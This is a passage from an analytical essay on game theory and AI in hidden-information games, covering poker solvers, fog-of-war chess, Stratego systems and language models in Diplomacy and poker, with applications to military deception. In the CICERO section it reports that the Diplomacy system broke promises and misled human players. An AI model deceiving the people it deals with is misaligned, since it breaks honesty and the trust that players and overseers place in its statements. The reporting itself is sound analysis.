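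In *Agents That Certify Their Own Exploits*, Li and Huang (2026) instead let the player choose how much risk to accept. Their program counts how often the opponent takes each action, and treats a difference from optimal play as a weakness only when chance can no longer explain it. It then calculates a reply to an opponent who has the suspected weakness with some probability and otherwise plays as well as he can. The program also calculates the most that any opponent could win against this reply, and discards the reply if that amount exceeds a fixed limit. If the program misjudges the opponent, it may win less, but its expected loss can't exceed the limit.

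Li and Huang tested the idea on Leduc hold'em, a simplified poker game somewhat larger than Kuhn poker. Against one opponent who made small errors almost everywhere, a hedged reply captured 46% of the possible gain with only 6% of the exploitability of the full best reply. That is much better than tossing a coin to choose between safe play and the full best reply, which in Kuhn poker gives half the gain for half the risk. But the program can check its replies exactly only because the game is small and it has all the rules. In a larger game, short matches often ended before the program had confirmed any weakness.

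Time was also the main obstacle for Hoehn and colleagues, who had programs play Kuhn poker against six opponents whose habits never changed. Against a typical opponent, the better of two learning methods took about 200 hands to come close to the maximum winnings, and the other still hadn't after 900. For most purposes, it was enough to study the opponent for about 50 hands and then exploit what the program had found, which worked well in matches of up to 400 hands. The programs could quickly win more than game-theoretically optimal play would have, even though they fell short of the maximum. A strong but mistaken first impression did a lot of damage because the program needed many hands to unlearn it. A deceiver would try to create such an impression, and unlike these opponents, he could change his habits once the program had learned them.

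### Many small fights or one big battle

Suppose a better player has a 55% chance of winning each engagement. In matching pennies, he would gain an average of only 0.1 per round. If a single battle decides a war, his chance of winning the war is also 55%. Over many separate engagements, however, luck tends to cancel out and his edge remains, so he is more likely to win most of them. His chance of doing so is 63% with 11 engagements, about 84% with 101, and more than 99.9% with 1,001.

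Weisiger's example of 1940 is close to the single battle. An AGI advising the German army might have improved the Ardennes attack's chance of success, but the attack could be made only once. A long campaign of thousands of drone strikes, air patrols or attempts to break into computer networks would suit an AGI better. The weaker side has the opposite interest and should try to settle the war in a few large gambles, which the stronger side can't always prevent.

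The calculation also assumes that the engagements are independent, but a single deception can affect all of them. Suppose a system wins 75% of its engagements if its picture of the enemy is right and 35% if the enemy has planted a false one, and that the two cases are equally likely. Its average is still 55%. But over 101 engagements it will almost certainly win most of them if the picture is right and lose most of them if it is wrong, so its chance of winning the series is about 50%. The extra engagements do not help unless the system uses the early losses to discover that something is wrong.

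### How far a known deceiver can mislead

Suppose a commander thinks there is a 30% chance that an armoured division faces him in the north. He will move his reserves there if he comes to think the chance is at least 50%, and the enemy wants him to move them. When the division is there, the enemy lets him see its tanks. When it isn't, the enemy puts out dummy tanks three times in seven and otherwise shows nothing. The commander can't tell the dummies from real tanks, but he knows how often the enemy uses them.

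He will see tanks 60% of the time, and half of those times they will be real. When he sees them, his belief that there is a division rises to 50%, and he moves his reserves. The other 40% of the time he sees nothing and knows that there is no division. His average belief is 0.6 × 50% + 0.4 × 0% = 30%, which is what it was before. If an observer knows the deceiver's strategy and reasons correctly about probabilities, any display that sometimes raises his belief must lower it enough at other times to keep the average the same.

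The enemy still gets the commander to move his reserves 60% of the time, twice as often as there is a division for them to meet. Economists call this kind of influence Bayesian persuasion. One side chooses what the other will see in order to steer its decisions, even though the other side knows how that choice is made.

However, an enemy whose methods the commander knows can deprive him of information but can't leave him worse off than if he had none. At a belief of 50%, moving the reserves and keeping them back are equally good for the commander, so he does no worse than if he had ignored the tanks. Similarly, a deceiver can make the sensor in matching pennies useless by lowering its accuracy from 75% to 50%. If he makes it wrong more often than right, a guesser who knows this will guess the opposite of what it indicates.

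This changes if the commander is mistaken about the enemy's strategy. Suppose he thinks the enemy puts out dummy tanks only one time in ten when no division is present. When he sees tanks, he will be 81% sure they are real, but the true figure is 50%. His average estimate of the chance that a division is present will be about 49% instead of 30%. The harm then depends on how well he understands his enemy, which a more capable system might do better.

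### Why lies worked on D-Day

A real enemy doesn't have to limit his use of dummy tanks to three times in seven. Once he sees that the commander reacts to tanks, he will want to put dummies out every time, and the commander will then have no reason to believe they are real. The economist Vincent Crawford sets out the general problem in *Deceived while Rational* (2019). If two enemies are fully rational and sending a message takes no resources, the message can't contain any information. Any information that helped the receiver would hurt the sender, so the sender would stop giving it, and the receiver would learn to ignore him. Yet in 1944 the Allies set up a fake invasion army in the Thames Estuary, roughly the kind of low-resource message that should fail by this argument, and the Germans over-defended Calais.

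Crawford (2003), in *Lying for Strategic Advantage*, explained this by assuming that some players are naive. A naive player starts from the literal meaning of a message and reasons only a few steps further. One receiver believes the message, another expects a lie and does the opposite, and a third expects the sender to have foreseen that. Sophisticated players know roughly how common each type is and choose the best response to the mixture.

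If naive players are common, a sophisticated sender tells the lie that fools the most common type of naive receiver. If sophisticated players are common enough on both sides, the result is the same as if nobody had sent a message. Even a sophisticated receiver can lose when naive senders are common. He may defend Calais because that is the right bet against most senders, but turn out to be facing a sophisticated one.

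Crawford's model also offers a possible reason why the Allies didn't pretend to attack Normandy and then land at Calais, the more valuable target. In the model's sensible equilibria, sophisticated senders always try for the less valuable victory, because sophisticated receivers would expect an attempt at the bigger one. Crawford concedes that the real history was much more complicated. The model is evidence that naivety could explain a success like Normandy, but not that the German command was naive in this way.

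A truthful signal can also deceive. In the Chinese novel *Three Kingdoms*, the general Kongming lies in ambush along a bad road and lights campfires there. His fleeing enemy Cao Cao, who has read that an army should feign strength where it is weak, takes the fires for a bluff, chooses that road and walks into the ambush. Crawford places Cao Cao's reasoning two steps beyond the literal meaning of the fires and Kongming's three steps beyond it. Kongming needed to be one step ahead of Cao Cao, and a fourth step would have sent him to the wrong road.

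Experiments show that people do reason in this limited way. Crawford describes one by Wang, Spezio and Camerer, in which a sender saw a number from 1 to 5 and reported a number to a receiver, who then picked one. The receiver did best by matching the true number, but the sender wanted the receiver to pick a higher one. In theory, the receiver should have ignored the report when their interests were far enough apart. Even then, receivers believed the reports too much, and senders told more of the truth than the theory predicted.

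In another experiment, by Brocas and colleagues, two players chose whether to bet against each other. They had different private information about which of three states (A, B or C) was the true one. Either player could earn a safe 10 by passing, and a bet took place only if both agreed. The payoffs were as follows.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 25 | 5 | 20 |
| Player 2 | 0 | 30 | 5 |

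Player 1 knew only whether the state was C, and Player 2 only whether it was A. When Player 1 knows that the state is A or B, the bet looks attractive because it pays 25 or 5. But Player 2 will never bet in state A, where he would get nothing, so the bet can happen only in B, where Player 1 gets just 5, and Player 1 should pass. Player 2, who sees an average of 17.5 in B or C, should then realise that Player 1 will bet only in C, where Player 2 gets 5, so he should pass too. Fully rational players would therefore never bet, but about half of the participants did because they didn't think hard enough about why the other side might be willing to accept.

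A system that reasoned a few steps further than such players could repeatedly win money from them, but a rival that reasoned equally well would decline to bet against it.

### People are bad at being random

An opponent has to randomise properly to stop a better player from winning more than the value of the game, and people find this difficult. In laboratory experiments, people who try to imitate a fair coin usually switch between heads and tails too often, because long runs don't look random to them. Suppose a player shows heads exactly half the time but switches after 60% of the rounds. Counting heads won't reveal the pattern, but a guesser who always predicts a switch will win 0.2 a round on average, as much as he would win from a player who showed heads 60% of the time.

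It doesn't take much intelligence to exploit patterns in people's choices. In the early 1950s David Hagelbarger and Claude Shannon, engineers at Bell Labs, built simple machines that looked for these patterns in games of matching pennies and won more often than they lost. Practice and high stakes make people less predictable, but not completely random. The economists Mark Walker and John Wooders found that professional tennis players at Wimbledon mixed their serves well enough that left and right won about equally often, but the players still switched direction more often than they would have by chance.

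An army can easily solve part of the problem by tossing a coin, but it also needs the right odds, which are often not even. If a column gains twice as much by crossing the northern pass as the southern one, and the defender can guard only one, it should take the northern pass only one time in three, because the defender is more likely to guard it. Calculating such odds for a real campaign is hard, and so is persuading a general to send his men down the worse road on the roll of a die. The movement of fuel and ammunition may also reveal the choice before anyone crosses.

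Weisiger's conclusion is thus correct for an ideal opponent but understates the gains available against real ones. Human staffs probably have habits that a capable system could find. The gain depends on how often the system can observe them and on whether the staffs know they need to randomize their choices.

### Where the theorem stops

The minimax theorem's guarantee does not hold when more than two players can form alliances, because two of them can combine against a third.

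An equilibrium strategy does not protect its user outside zero-sum games, for example in a crisis that both states would rather settle, because an opponent who departs from the equilibrium may hurt both sides. Such a game has no single value that each side can guarantee, and it may have several equilibria with very different results. Honest messages can also become worth sending. A strong state may want to show its strength to win concessions without fighting, but showing how it plans to fight may teach the enemy how to stop it. A system that had learned only to be unpredictable would do badly in such a crisis, where it might need the other side to believe a promise.

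The players must also know the rules. Randomising perfectly between two passes is no protection against an enemy who knows of a third.

Even when all the conditions hold, von Neumann's proof shows only that an optimal strategy exists, and finding that strategy in a large game is very hard. Kuhn thought real poker was far too complex to analyse completely in his day, but that the only obstacle was computation. Nobody plays games of that size perfectly, so each side makes errors the other can exploit, and a player who can calculate more has an advantage they wouldn't have in the three-card game.

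## What AI has achieved in poker, fog-of-war chess and Stratego

AI systems now beat the best human players at several games with much hidden information, including some far too large to solve exactly. The search methods that won at chess and Go were not enough for these games, and even Kuhn's three-card poker shows why.

### Why the methods of chess fail

A chess program tries a move, then each reply to it, and continues for as long as time allows. It estimates which side is better off in each position it reaches and works backwards to find the best first move. This works because the value of a chess position depends only on where the pieces are and how both sides play from there.

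This rule fails when information is hidden. In Kuhn's game, betting with the King earns more than passing only if the opponent sometimes calls with the Queen, and the opponent has no reason to call unless the bet might be a bluff. The value of betting with the King therefore depends on how often the bettor would have bet with the Jack, a card he isn't holding. *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information* (Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2025) describes a web of such dependencies, in which choosing one action more often changes the value of others. A program that examines only its actual hand will miss these dependencies.

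An obvious fix is to estimate how likely each of the opponent's hidden choices is and pick the best reply to that estimate. *Test-time Reinforcement Learning in Imperfect Information Games* (Kubicek, Lisý and Sandholm, 2026) uses a coin game to show why this is dangerous. One player hides a coin, choosing which side faces up, and the other guesses the side. The guesser wins 1 for correctly calling heads, 2 for correctly calling tails and nothing for a wrong call. In equilibrium, both players choose heads two thirds of the time.

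Suppose a program chooses its calls on the assumption that the hider plays this way. Calling heads earns 1 with probability 2/3, and calling tails earns 2 with probability 1/3. Both calls earn 2/3 on average, so the program could call tails every time without lowering its expected winnings. But a hider who learns of this will always show heads, and the program will win nothing. A correct assumption about an ideal opponent can therefore still lead to a strategy that a real opponent could beat every time.

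### Learning from regret

A program for such a game has to work out its play for all possible cards together. Counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), which Martin Zinkevich and colleagues published in 2007, does this by having the program play against itself repeatedly. After each round, the program calculates, for every decision, how much more or less each action would have earned on average than its current mix of actions did. This difference is the action's regret, which the program adds up over all rounds. In the next round, it picks each action with a probability proportional to its total regret, leaving out any action whose total is zero or less.

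Suppose the first player in Kuhn's game holds the Jack, and both players begin by choosing every action half the time. If he bets, he wins 1 chip when the opponent folds and loses 2 when the opponent calls, so he loses 0.5 on average. If he passes, he loses 1.25 on average, partly because he calls half of the opponent's bets with a card that can't win. His mixture of the two loses 0.875 on average. Betting does 0.375 better than the mixture and passing does 0.375 worse, so their regrets are +0.375 and −0.375. Because only betting has a positive regret, he bets every Jack in round two.

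The second player has also changed his strategy. Calling with the Queen or King did better than folding in round one, so in round two he always calls with them, and the first player loses 2 by betting with the Jack. Passing would have lost only 1, because the first player now folds the Jack when the second player bets. This adds 1 to the regret for passing, bringing it to 0.625.

| Round | Share of Jacks he bets | Average result of betting | Average result of passing | Total regret for betting | Total regret for passing |
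|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | −0.5 | −1.25 | 0.375 | −0.375 |
| 2 | 100% | −2 | −1 | 0.375 | 0.625 |

In round three he therefore bets with 37.5% of his Jacks. The rate keeps moving up and down after that, but in a two-player zero-sum game the average over all rounds approaches a Nash equilibrium. In Kuhn's game that means bluffing with at most a third of the Jacks, and the program gets there without any instruction to bluff.

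The word "counterfactual" refers to a weight by which the program multiplies each regret. The weight is the probability that the deal and the opponent's choices would lead to that decision if the player always tried to reach it. In this example the weight is one third in both rounds, so the table leaves it out.

### Solving part of the game during play

No-limit Texas hold'em has too many situations for a program to work out each one in this detail beforehand. Poker programs prepare a rough strategy for the whole game, known as a blueprint, and during play they recalculate the strategy for the part of the game they have reached. Recalculating raises the same problem as the coin game, because the best play from that point depends on what the opponent did earlier.

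The usual remedy gives the opponent an imaginary choice at the start of the recalculated part. With each hand he might hold, he can play on or stop and take what he could have earned against the blueprint. The program then looks for a strategy that gives him no reason to play on with any hand. Kubicek and colleagues explain that an exact solution to this altered game can't be more exploitable than the blueprint.

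The guarantee can be very conservative. If the guesser's blueprint in the coin game calls heads half the time, the remedy leaves it unchanged, because a shift towards either side would help a hider who had chosen the other. Yet calling heads two thirds of the time would be better overall. In larger games, though, recalculation often improves on the blueprint.

Using these methods, Libratus beat four leading professionals at two-player poker in 2017, and Pluribus later won at tables of six, according to Clubic's *Après les échecs et le Go, l'IA fait tomber Stratego*. Pluribus matters for the argument about war because the minimax theorem's guarantee does not extend to six players. Methods built on equilibrium can evidently win without that guarantee, at least in a game that gives players little scope for alliances.

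AlphaStar, the StarCraft II system that Scharre discusses, relied on training alone and did no search during play. DeepMind trained it against a league of opponents, some of which were trained to find its weaknesses. It reached Grandmaster level, the rank of the game's strongest human players, according to *GAE Falls Short in Imperfect-Information Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (2026).

The search methods used in poker were hard to carry over to larger games. In Texas hold'em, each player has one of only 1,326 possible private hands, so a program can consider every hand either player might have and everything each might suspect about the other. In a game with more hidden information, there are far too many possibilities to consider this way.

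### Obscuro and fog-of-war chess

In fog-of-war chess, players see only their own pieces and the squares those pieces can move to. There is no check or checkmate, and a player wins by capturing the enemy king, often with a piece the opponent had not seen. Players must calculate precisely while quickly gaining and losing information. The number of possible enemy positions a player has to consider may rise from hundreds to millions, then fall back to hundreds a few moves later.

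The hardest part is accounting for what each player knows about the other's knowledge. The poker methods would have to include every position that White thinks Black might think White considers possible, and so on without end. In fog-of-war chess, this set can contain more than 10¹⁸ positions. *General search techniques without common knowledge for imperfect-information games* (Zhang and Sandholm, 2026) shows that a chain of nine such steps connects two positions that look unrelated, each reached after only two moves a side.

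Their program, Obscuro, keeps a list of every position that fits its observations, about 17,000 on average. On each turn it samples a few hundred of them and goes through five steps:

1. It builds a small game from the sample and from its calculations on the previous turn. It drops an old position if it knows that the opponent knows that Obscuro has ruled the position out.
2. It calculates an approximate equilibrium of this small game with a fast descendant of CFR.
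3. It looks further ahead along promising lines. One side follows the calculated strategy while the other also tries neglected moves, and the two sides take turns in these roles. Stockfish, an ordinary chess engine, scores the new positions as if both players could see the whole board.
4. It repeats the second and third steps until its time runs out.
5. It chooses a move, drawing at random from at most three candidates and often simply playing the most probable one.

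Dropping positions in the first step removes the theoretical guarantee, since a dropped position could still matter. Zhang and Sandholm accept this because the shortcut makes the search possible and usually does little harm.

The limit on randomness in the last step is more surprising, but Obscuro scored 70.2% against a version without it, probably because many low-probability moves are only noise from an unfinished calculation. However, neither version studies its opponent's habits, so the experiment could not show whether a patient opponent would benefit from Obscuro's greater predictability.

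Obscuro first beat the best earlier program, scoring 85.1% over 1,000 games. It then won 97 of 100 completed games against human players of varying strength. In 2024 it beat the player at the top of the Chess.com rankings 16 to 4 in a 20-game match. The match took two days, so he had a night to study the first ten games. If the two had been equally strong, the chance of a result at least this lopsided in either direction would have been about 1.2%. Obscuro ran on a desktop computer with a six-core processor.

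Zhang and Sandholm also measured how much extra thinking time helps Obscuro. They played versions of the program against each other in matches of 10,000 games, giving one version twice as long per move as the other.

| Time per move of the slower-thinking version | Its score against half that time |
|---|---|
| 1/8 second | 56.4% |
| 1/4 second | 56.5% |
| 1/2 second | 56.7% |
| 1 second | 54.0% |
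| 2 seconds | 53.7% |
| 4 seconds | 52.3% |
| 8 seconds | 52.4% |
| 16 seconds | 52.3% |

Each early doubling of thinking time adds about 45 points on the Elo scale, which chess uses to rate players, and the last three doublings together add about 16. If these gains add up, thinking 256 times as long raises the rating by about 240 points, almost exactly the margin by which Obscuro beat the top human.

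The shrinking gains from extra thinking time are weak evidence that the fog imposes a ceiling, because ordinary chess programs also gain less from each doubling of thinking time, although nothing is hidden from them. The experiment also varied only the time given to one fixed method. Changing the method helped much more. Obscuro's new search beat the previous best program even with a crude scoring rule that counted pieces and visible squares, which suggests that thinking time is a poor measure of capability in general.

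### DeepNash and the problem of going in circles

Stratego has far more hidden information than fog-of-war chess. Each player secretly arranges 40 pieces of various ranks, and the opponent can see where they are but not what they are. When two pieces meet, both players learn their identities, and the weaker piece usually leaves the board. A player wins by capturing the enemy flag. There are more than 10³³ possible arrangements, so a program can't list them all the way Obscuro lists possible positions in fog-of-war chess. Players must conceal their own arrangement for hundreds of moves while inferring the opponent's from how the pieces behave. They can also bluff by advancing a low-ranking piece boldly, which the opponent may mistake for a general.

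Self-play is a natural way to train for such a game, but simple self-play tends to cycle through the same strategies. Suppose a system learns to defend two mountain passes against a copy of itself. If the defender favours the north, the attacker learns to go south, the defender follows, and the attacker returns to the north. Each change improves play against the current opponent, but neither side settles on choosing a pass by coin toss.

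Regularisation damps these swings by making it expensive for a strategy to stray from a reference strategy. The method behind DeepNash, a Stratego system that DeepMind presented in 2022, changes each player's reward for an action to

reward − η ln(*p* / *r*) + η ln(*p*′ / *r*′),

where *p* is the probability with which he chose his action, *r* is the reference strategy's probability for it, and *p*′ and *r*′ are the same quantities for the opponent. The number η sets the strength of the pull. If the reference chooses an action half the time and the player chooses it 80% of the time, he pays 0.47η whenever he uses it. Training then either weakens the pull gradually or lets the reference follow the improving strategy. Under suitable conditions, the result approaches an equilibrium.

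DeepNash won 42 of 50 counted games on the website Gravon and ranked among the site's top three players. Sokota and colleagues, who built a rival system and so have an interest in the comparison, object that most strong players had already left Gravon, and that DeepNash's opponents did not know they were facing a program with a fixed strategy. A later result supports their objection. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9, and most of the highest-ranked players who faced it beat it.

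### Ataraxos

Sokota and colleagues built Ataraxos, which also learns from self-play without human games. One neural network arranges the pieces and another moves them. Training begins with a strong pull towards random play and large changes to the strategy, and both shrink as training goes on. When the researchers relaxed the pull too fast, the system improved quickly at first, then lost the randomness in its play, stopped learning and often became easy to exploit.

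A third network, the belief network, predicts the identities of the enemy's hidden pieces. The researchers can see both sides in self-play, so they can train the network to make these predictions from what one player has observed. During a real game, it generates many plausible arrangements of the enemy's army, in rough proportion to their probability.

Before each move, Ataraxos samples such arrangements and plays every candidate move forward for up to 40 turns, with the move network choosing for both sides. It averages the estimated results for each candidate, makes one more small adjustment to its strategy for this decision, and draws its move at random from the adjusted strategy. This takes about 1.3 seconds.

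The researchers removed parts of the search to see what each contributed:

| Version of Ataraxos | Elo rating |
|---|---|
| Move network alone, no search | 2095 |
| Full search with the belief network | 2218 |
| Search that assumes the enemy has moved at random | 2148 |
| Search with no pull towards the move network's strategy | 1733 |

The belief network seems to account for more than half of the gain from searching, though the margins of error overlap slightly. In the last row, the search runs without the pull, so it relies entirely on its simulation and chooses whatever would work best against an enemy who plays like the move network. Other opponents don't play that way, and the result is much worse than not searching at all. Kuhn's game showed the same trade-off, between exploiting an opponent and becoming exploitable, on a small scale.

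In July 2025 Ataraxos played 20 games of Stratego over three weeks against Pim Niemeijer, a four-time world champion who has topped the rankings for more than 600 weeks. It won 15, drew 4 and lost 1. The organisers paid Niemeijer extra for every win and draw. He also knew that the system would not adapt to him, so he could probe for a weakness and exploit it repeatedly. Vincent de Boer, another world champion, considered this a large handicap for the machine. At that year's world championship, Ataraxos won 38 of 40 demonstration games against visitors and lost the other 2.

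Training Ataraxos cost less than $8,000 at 2025 prices, compared with an estimated $3 million to $4.5 million for DeepNash. Cheaper hardware explains only part of the difference, because Ataraxos also needed only about 160 million practice games, while DeepNash used 5.5 billion. For a military planner, the low cost may matter as much as how well it plays, because small states and private groups could afford such training if they had a simulator to train in.

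Human players described Ataraxos's style as unfamiliar. It uses some common bluffs less often than people do, and it tries others that people think too risky. Its arrangements are harder to predict, and its pieces are harder to identify from their movements. Infobae's *Una IA le ganó al mejor jugador de Stratego de la historia* (2026) quotes Gabriele Farina, one of the system's developers, as saying that a person may get scared when their most valuable piece is exposed, whereas the system doesn't overcorrect and give away its secrets. Hill and Blair had warned that commanders might refuse plans they could not understand, and play like this would test their willingness to accept such plans. RMF24's *Rywale bez szans. Sztuczna inteligencja ograła najlepszych w kolejnej grze strategicznej* reports that Farina himself thinks people must be able to assess the reasons for a model's decisions before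 they use it.

Ataraxos is probably not close to the best possible Stratego play. Its search makes only one adjustment per decision, which limits how much it can gain from more computing power. Kubicek and colleagues have since developed a way for a program to keep training during a game. In Battleship, a program using this method won more than 80% of its games against an opponent that did not.

They also prove that a pull towards a fixed starting strategy limits the damage such training can do. If a program retrains for the whole game, its exploitability afterwards is at most

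ε + *R* √(4ε / η),

where ε is the exploitability of the starting strategies and *R* is the largest payoff. The bound is loose. With *R* and η both equal to 1, a starting exploitability of 0.01 could still rise to 0.21.

### A real-time game with feints

In the online strategy game Generals.io, both players move at the same time, every half second, whereas players in Stratego and fog-of-war chess take turns and have time to think. Each player has a base, called a general, on a grid of up to 23 by 23 squares, and sees only the squares next to his own territory. The first to capture the enemy general wins. A player can feint on one flank, or send an army through the fog to attack an undefended base from behind.

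*Superhuman AI for Generals.io Using Self-Play Reinforcement Learning* (Straka, Lisý and Schmid, 2026) describes a system trained in seven days on four graphics processors. It learned only from winning and losing, and it does no search during play. In two months on the public ladder, it led all ten weekly rankings and won 82.5% of its 1,147 rated games. It won 189 games and lost 67 against the player whom the community regards as the best ever, and won 32 and lost 18 against another player of similar rating.

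The researchers also found that one part of the network gives most weight to the area where the hidden enemy general is likely to be. After the armies had met, but before the general was visible, this part picked out the correct block of nine squares on 32% of turns, compared with 1.6% for a random guess. In one game its estimate narrowed even though no new enemy appeared, perhaps because an enemy based nearby would have attacked by then.

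The game offers one reliable source of information, a public scoreboard showing how much land and how many troops each side has. The system uses the scoreboard's history to infer what the enemy is doing out of sight. Speed may also explain some of the victories, since few people can make a considered choice every half second.

### Why the winners still lose games

Obscuro lost a fifth of its games against the top human in fog-of-war chess, and the separate system for Generals.io lost about a quarter of its games against that game's best human player. Some of these losses would remain even if the systems played perfectly.

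The opening of fog-of-war chess shows why. After one common pair of first moves, White can either attack a pawn or bring out the queen to a square where it threatens the black king. Black can't see which move White has chosen and has no reply that meets both threats, like a commander who has two passes to guard and only one garrison. If Black always protected the king, White could safely go for the pawn every time. So Black must sometimes leave the king open, and will sometimes lose it on White's next move. Ten of the 10,000 games that Obscuro played against itself ended within six moves a side because one player had left the king open to this attack. Zhang and Sandholm think most or all of those games may be consistent with optimal play.

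So any beginner has a small chance of beating Obscuro. A system designed to exploit weak players would avoid such gambles against them and try to win slowly, but Obscuro doesn't assess how strong its opponent is. It also takes big risks when it is behind. In a lost position against the top human player, it moved its queen by a long route around the board, hidden from him, and left its own king undefended. He didn't see the attack, which he could easily have stopped, and Obscuro captured his king.

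Researchers can't tell from a score alone whether a system lost because a good gamble failed or because its opponent had found a weakness. They can measure exploitability exactly in small games, but not in Stratego or fog-of-war chess, so nobody knows how far these systems are from optimal play. Go programs far above human level have lost to people who found their weaknesses, so a superhuman system isn't necessarily unbeatable.

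Long series of games against a fixed system are the best substitute for an exact measurement. The evidence from Barrage, a faster form of Stratego with eight pieces a side, is encouraging for Ataraxos. Niemeijer first played 50 games against the version without search, winning 21, losing 26 and drawing 3. He then played 50 against the full system, which used the same arrangements and had a similar style. Despite his practice in the first series, he did worse, winning 14, losing 31 and drawing 5. His 20 games of full Stratego are weaker evidence, because a habit that shows up 60% of the time instead of 50% can easily go unnoticed in 20 trials.

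Ataraxos lost 28% of its Barrage games against Niemeijer but only 5% of its full Stratego games, even though Barrage hides far fewer pieces. This also complicates the idea that more hidden information means more luck, though the comparison is rough because the researchers trained a separate system for each game. Barrage games are shorter, which leaves less time for small advantages to accumulate. A long game helps the better player for the same reason that many separate engagements do.

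### What these results settle

The results refute the claim that hidden information by itself defeats AI. They also count against Tangredi's rule that false inputs produce false outputs. In Stratego, Ataraxos's inputs included moves that its opponent chose partly to mislead it, and it still beat the most successful player in the game's history. It had encountered the full range of bluffs that its own strategies could produce during self-play, and had learned how much weight to give them. Tangredi's opponents are therefore right that a system trained to win can learn both to bluff and to discount bluffs.

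Their further claim, that uncertainty may widen the better player's lead, has less support. People almost never beat the strongest programs at ordinary chess, but the top fog-of-war player won four of twenty games against Obscuro. Obscuro may be further from perfect play than those programs are, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the fog. Still, the result fits Weisiger's argument that even a very capable player will lose a noticeable share of contests when the other side can hide. AI lost a small share of its games in Stratego and a larger share in fog-of-war chess, but it won the match in both.

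The advantage would also shrink against an equal opponent. When Obscuro played itself, both sides were equally skilled, and White scored 57.5% because it moved first.

All these games have imperfect information, but none has incomplete information in the sense that matters most for war. Obscuro's list of possible positions always contains the true one. A Stratego player cannot add a forty-first piece or give a scout the powers of a general, and when two pieces fight, both players learn what they are. The systems learned from simulators that reproduce the rules exactly. Sokota and colleagues limit their claim to problems for which someone can build a fast and accurate simulator.

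The victories over human champions also came in contests between two sides with opposed interests. Ataraxos set records in Hanabi, a card game in which partners give each other hints, but its partners were copies of itself. In bridge, partners exchange information through bidding, which their opponents also hear. An AI beat world champions at bridge in 2022, but Clubic notes that the organisers had left out the bidding.

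## Bluffing, bargaining and crisis simulations with language models

Governments at war look for allies, issue threats and lie to neutrals as well as to enemies. The systems that won at poker and Stratego did not have to talk to other players or keep promises. To study these parts of conflict, researchers use games with more players or free conversation, and increasingly they use language models, the general-purpose AI systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

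### What changes with a third player

Suppose Anna, Boris and Clara each secretly write down the name of one of the others. If two of them name each other, they win one chip each and the third loses two. Otherwise nobody wins or loses anything. The game is zero-sum and everyone knows the rules, but no strategy protects a player from losing on average, as flipping a fair coin does in matching pennies. If Anna and Boris agree beforehand to name each other, Clara loses two chips every time, whichever name she writes. Their agreement is a Nash equilibrium, because no player can gain by changing only their own choice. An agreement between Clara and either of the others would be one too.

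Clara has to make Anna doubt that Boris will keep his word and believe that Clara will keep hers, and she can't do that by calculation. A more intelligent player may be better at it, but success depends on what Anna believes, on Clara's record in earlier games and on what Boris is privately telling Anna.

Self-play also works less well in games with several equilibria, because a system may settle on one that its human partners don't use. Researchers at Meta ran into this problem in 2021 with the board game Diplomacy, in which seven players control the great powers of Europe before the First World War. An army can rarely take ground without support from another army, often an ally's, so players bargain in private before they write their orders. All orders take effect at once, and players are free to break their promises.

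In a two-player version of Diplomacy without conversation, Meta's system learned to play at a superhuman level by playing against itself. In the seven-player game, also without conversation, a system trained the same way learned a style of play that was incompatible with that of programs trained on human games. The researchers concluded that self-play alone might not be enough for Diplomacy.

### CICERO

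Meta's next system, CICERO, learned from the records and messages of about 40,000 human games. In 2022 it became the first AI to play the full game, with private conversations in English, at the level of strong human players. It linked its planning to its conversation as follows:

1. It predicted each player's moves from the board and the messages so far.
2. It looked for better moves, with a pull towards what human players would do, much as DeepNash's training pulls it towards a reference strategy.
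3. It chose a move for itself and a helpful move that the person it was talking to might agree to.
4. A language model wrote messages that fitted those two moves.
5. Filters removed nonsense and any message likely to hurt CICERO's position, such as one that warned a victim of an attack.

CICERO played 40 games anonymously in an online league against 82 people. Its average score was 25.8%, while its opponents averaged 12.4%, and it ranked in the top 10% of players who had played more than one game.

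The score doesn't measure how much talking helped CICERO. Wichayaporn Wongkamjan and colleagues ran about two dozen more games between people and CICERO in 2024 and found that it consistently outplayed people but had difficulty with deception and persuasion. Its victories therefore seem to have come mostly from good moves.

Researchers dispute whether CICERO deceived people at all. Meta described it as largely honest, since it was supposed to write only messages that matched its plans at the time. Peter Park and colleagues disagreed in a 2024 survey of AI deception. In one of their examples, CICERO, playing France, agreed with Germany to attack England in the North Sea. It then promised to defend England there, and told Germany that England had been fooled.

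Some of CICERO's broken promises may have resulted from a later change of plan. Meta's safeguards checked individual messages against a plan but did not require CICERO to stick to it afterwards. Promises broken this way would not count as military deception, which has to be deliberate, although the victim loses just as much territory. The North Sea promise is harder to attribute to a change of plan, because the agreement with Germany came first.

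### Language models at the poker table

Unlike CICERO, which was built for one game, today's general models have been trained on a lot of text about poker but usually get no special training to play it. *GTO Wizard Benchmark* (Provost, Ilenic and colleagues, 2026) tests them at two-player no-limit Texas hold'em against a program that plays close to equilibrium. The benchmark corrects the results for luck, so it needs only a tenth as many hands for the same precision. The program beat Slumbot, the winner of the 2018 computer poker championship, by 19.4 big blinds per 100 hands. A big blind is the larger of the two forced bets that open each hand.

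In *PokerSkill*, Li, Wang and Huang (2026) tried to improve the models' play without training them or letting them consult a solver. Their software identifies the kind of hand and betting sequence the model faces, looks up expert players' written advice for that situation, and rules out unreasonable actions. The model chooses among the rest. The table shows losses to the GTO Wizard program in big blinds per 100 hands.

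| Model | Loss without help | Loss with PokerSkill |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 13.2 ± 2.5 | 5.7 ± 2.1 |
| GPT-5.3 | 16.0 ± 3.0 | not given |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 17.0 ± 2.8 | 8.7 ± 6.4 |
| GPT-5.4 | 17.8 ± 3.7 | not given |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 20.4 ± 4.4 | 8.0 ± 2.9 |

Li and colleagues call the models' unaided play catastrophic, which seems harsh. A player who folded every hand would lose 75, and GPT-5.5 without help did somewhat better than Slumbot, though the margins of error just overlap. But some of the mistakes were very basic. In one hand, Claude Opus 4.6 held three fours, but its written reasoning described a king and a queen that had not made even a pair.

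Written advice can cut this weakness by half or more, so it isn't a hard limit. But the advice came from people who had studied what solvers do, so the result doesn't show that the models could have found good play on their own. The test may also understate how exploitable they are. The GTO Wizard program plays close to equilibrium and doesn't adapt to its opponent, and in Kuhn's game such a player gains nothing from most of its opponent's mistakes. An opponent who studied a model's habits could probably win more.

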